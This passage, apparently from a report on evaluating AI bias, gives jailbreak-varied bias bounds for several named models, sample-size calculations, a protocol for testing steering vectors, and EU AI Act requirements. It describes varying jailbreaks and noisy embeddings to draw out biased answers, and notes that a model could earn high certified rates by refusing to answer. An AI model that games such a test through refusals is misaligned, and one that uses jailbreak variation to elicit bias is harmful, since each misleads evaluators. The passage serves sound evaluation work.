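| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

These models are now old, but GPT-4's results illustrate a general problem with fixed tests. The model appeared almost perfectly unbiased both without added text and with the original jailbreak, and its bias became visible only when the jailbreak varied.

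Fifty draws without a biased answer certify only that at least 93% of answers are unbiased. Certifying 99% would take 368 draws without a biased answer. Each certificate also covers only one sentence and one distribution of added text. It describes typical draws from that distribution, so an attacker who searches for the worst text could elicit biased answers much more often.

The bound also depends on the bias detector, which agreed with human judges in 76% of cases. If a detector raised no false alarms but missed half of the biased responses, a certified rate of 93% unbiased responses would guarantee a true rate of only 86%. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model could receive a high certified rate by declining to answer.

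The same method works for a model that takes images. An evaluator could randomly sample the rooms where the blind user's assistant will operate and count how often the assistant finds the doctor. Chaudhary and colleagues argue in their later work on Lumos that sampling provides the strongest guarantee available for real deployments, partly because providers often keep their models' parameters secret.

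### What access to representations adds

The bound itself depends only on the sample and the accuracy of the judge, so access to representations does not strengthen it. A steered model needs as many test cases as an unsteered one, even if its developer has a convincing explanation of how the steering works.

Access can still help evaluators find failures. Adding noise to a jailbreak's embedding requires access to the model, so Chaudhary and colleagues could not try it on GPT-4, Gemini or Claude. On the open model Vicuna 13B, tests with 48 racial stereotypes gave average bounds of 92% to 100% for mixtures of jailbreaks, 71% to 92% for meaningless strings and 51% to 78% for noisy embeddings. Evaluators could have found much of this bias using text alone, since only 76% of results were unbiased with the original jailbreak, but the noisy embeddings gave the lowest bounds. Ordinary users cannot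 type a noisy embedding, so that result matters mainly if attackers can run the model themselves.

Representations could also reduce the number of labelled cases a test needs. Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.6 with whether the assistant makes a mistake. An evaluator can compute the score for a very large unlabelled collection and use it to correct for chance differences between that collection and the labelled sample. This reduces the variance of the estimated error rate by 0.6², or 36%, so the test needs about 36% fewer labelled cases for the same precision. If the probe is poor, the estimate is still sound, but the test needs about as many labelled cases as it would without the probe.

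Finally, certifying the embeddings a hospital releases requires access, because testing one model's answers cannot bound what other classifiers will do with those embeddings.

### How many cases a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is valid whatever the true error rates are. If n independent cases produce an estimated rate, the probability that it is wrong by t or more is at most

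2 exp(−2nt²).

To estimate a gap between two groups to within 2 percentage points, an evaluator can estimate each group's rate to within 1 point. Allowing each estimate a 2.5% chance of failure gives 95% confidence overall and requires ln(80) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 22,000 cases per group. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference requires only ln(40) / 0.02², or about 9,200 cases per group. The usual normal approximation requires even fewer cases, but it does not give an exact guarantee.

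| Aim, at 95% confidence | Method | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to within 2 points, through each group's rate | Hoeffding | 22,000 per group |
| Gap to within 2 points, directly | Hoeffding | 9,200 per group |
| Gap to within 2 points, any rates | Normal approximation | 4,800 per group |
| Gap to within 2 points, both rates near 90% | Normal approximation | 1,700 per group |
| All 14 cells to within 1 point each | Hoeffding | 32,000 per cell |
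| All 14 cells to within 5 points each | Hoeffding | 1,300 per cell |

The 14 cells are the combinations of two genders and seven racial categories. Since all 14 estimates must hold at once, each can have at most a 0.05/14 probability of failing. Estimating every cell to within 1 percentage point requires about 443,000 cases in total, while 5 points requires about 18,000. A large provider could run the 5-point test, but the 1-point test would be very expensive if people had to label every image.

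To compare how often a model misses collapsed lungs in men and women, an evaluator needs patients who have a collapsed lung. In the Vietnamese collection that Yang and colleagues used in 2024, only about 44 of the 6,354 X-rays (0.7%) show one. If these were split evenly between 22 men and 22 women, the confidence interval for the gap in miss rates could extend up to 30 percentage points either way. Repeated images of one patient also add less information than images of new patients, and the Boston collection's 357,167 images come from only 61,927 people.

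Matched pairs can reduce the number of cases a test needs. Suppose an evaluator edits each photograph so that the same doctor appears once as a man and once as a woman, and the assistant is right about one but wrong about the other in 5% of pairs. About 480 pairs are then enough to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points, by the normal approximation. But the result describes edited photographs, and the editing may add clues that real photographs lack.

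Testing on more images does not make up for testing at too few hospitals. If a model passes at every one of k randomly chosen hospitals, then with 95% confidence it would pass at no less than a fraction 0.05^(1/k) of all hospitals. For five hospitals this lower bound is only 55%, and raising it to 95% would take 59 hospitals without a failure. A provider that tests at a handful of sites can support claims about those sites, but not about hospitals in general.

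### A test that could settle the question

Suppose a developer claims that steering keeps the assistant's recognition rates for male and female doctors within 5 percentage points of each other, without making it worse at recognising either. A decisive test must be able to refute this claim, so the developer should publish the 5-point limit and the permitted loss of accuracy before anyone collects the test data.

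The developer must then freeze the steering vector, layer, strength, prompt and any decision threshold. Otherwise the best result may be due to luck. If a developer tries 20 useless vectors on separate samples, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best will appear to narrow the gap by almost 6 points on average. Freezing the thresholds matters as much as freezing the vector. In 2024, Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset, which a hospital with no labelled images of its own could not do.

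The test should use sites that supplied no data for training the model or for fitting or tuning the steering vector. Testing there would reveal corrections that work only for the original population, as many of those from Boston did. The testers should also measure attributes that the developer did not try to correct. A vector fitted to gender may change how the model treats older people. In CLIP, switching off features for age reduced gender skew more than switching off features for gender did.

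The frozen model needs several comparisons on the same images. The unsteered model shows how much steering changed, and a model with a carefully written instruction shows whether steering was necessary. Random directions of the same size show whether the chosen direction matters, since almost any disturbance can shrink a gap by making the model guess. Every alternative should get as much tuning as the steering vector. *COFT* (2026) does this for language models, tuning its own method, which constrains each step of writing, as well as activation steering and neutral rewriting of the prompt. It reports that its own method balances bias and usefulness better than either alternative. If an instruction does as well as steering, the developer can use the instruction, which works without access to the model's internals.

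The results should include every combination of gender and race, with the worst one stated prominently. Separate comparisons by gender and by race can both look perfect when the model is unfair:

| Doctors recognised | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Black | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If each race-gender cell has equal numbers, a model can miss white women and Black men three times as often as white men and Black women, yet show no gap by gender or by race. The worst cell's rate also needs an uncertainty interval that accounts for the number of cells. If a model's true recognition rate for doctors were 90% in all 14 cells, and each cell had 100 cases, the lowest measured rate would still average about 85%. Publishing the rates as well as the gaps shows when a model is equally bad for everyone.

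After the random sample, a separate group of testers who fully understand the steering method should try to make the model fail. They might add misleading badges, change the lighting or reword the question. This reveals defences that work only against familiar attacks. Because the testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, their success rate does not estimate how often failures occur in use. Their results should stay separate from those of the random sample. If the developer changes the model in response, the random test has to start again with new images.

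The test must also be repeated after every update to the model, the steering or the surrounding software, because a steering vector is specific to one model's representations and retraining can change what a direction represents. If each test has a 5% risk of error, four tests have a combined risk of up to 20%. Limiting each test's risk to 1.25% keeps the total at or below 5%, but showing that a gap is within 2 points then requires about 12,700 cases per group instead of 9,200. The provider also needs a complete record of each version. Bouaziz and colleagues could not calculate the variation between their training runs because the records no longer existed.

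If a model passed every part of the test, we would have a statistical guarantee about its answers in the sampled places and evidence that steering was responsible, but no guarantee that it could withstand every attacker.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles bear directly on such a test. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and to reflect the setting of use. Providers must also look for harmful biases in the data and take measures against them.

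Article 13, on transparency, requires that deployers, such as hospitals and employers, be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy and robustness, the known circumstances that can affect them and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The article does not require an explanation of the model's representations.

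Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to mislead it. The article does not specify a certified radius or a maximum permitted gap between groups.

None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which include many medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The blind user's assistant may fall under neither annex.

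Under the Act's amended Article 11, technical documentation must "demonstrate" that a system complies. A provider can do this with test results, and mathematical proof is not required. A theorem about linear erasure would not be enough by itself, because the requirements concern how the system performs. A well-designed sampling test fits them better, although the articles do not require one either. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of medical AI.

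The 2026 regulation also affects who can run the test. Its new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The limit on sharing could make it difficult to send labelled images to an independent laboratory. Outside testers may instead have to send their test software to each hospital and receive only the counts for each group.
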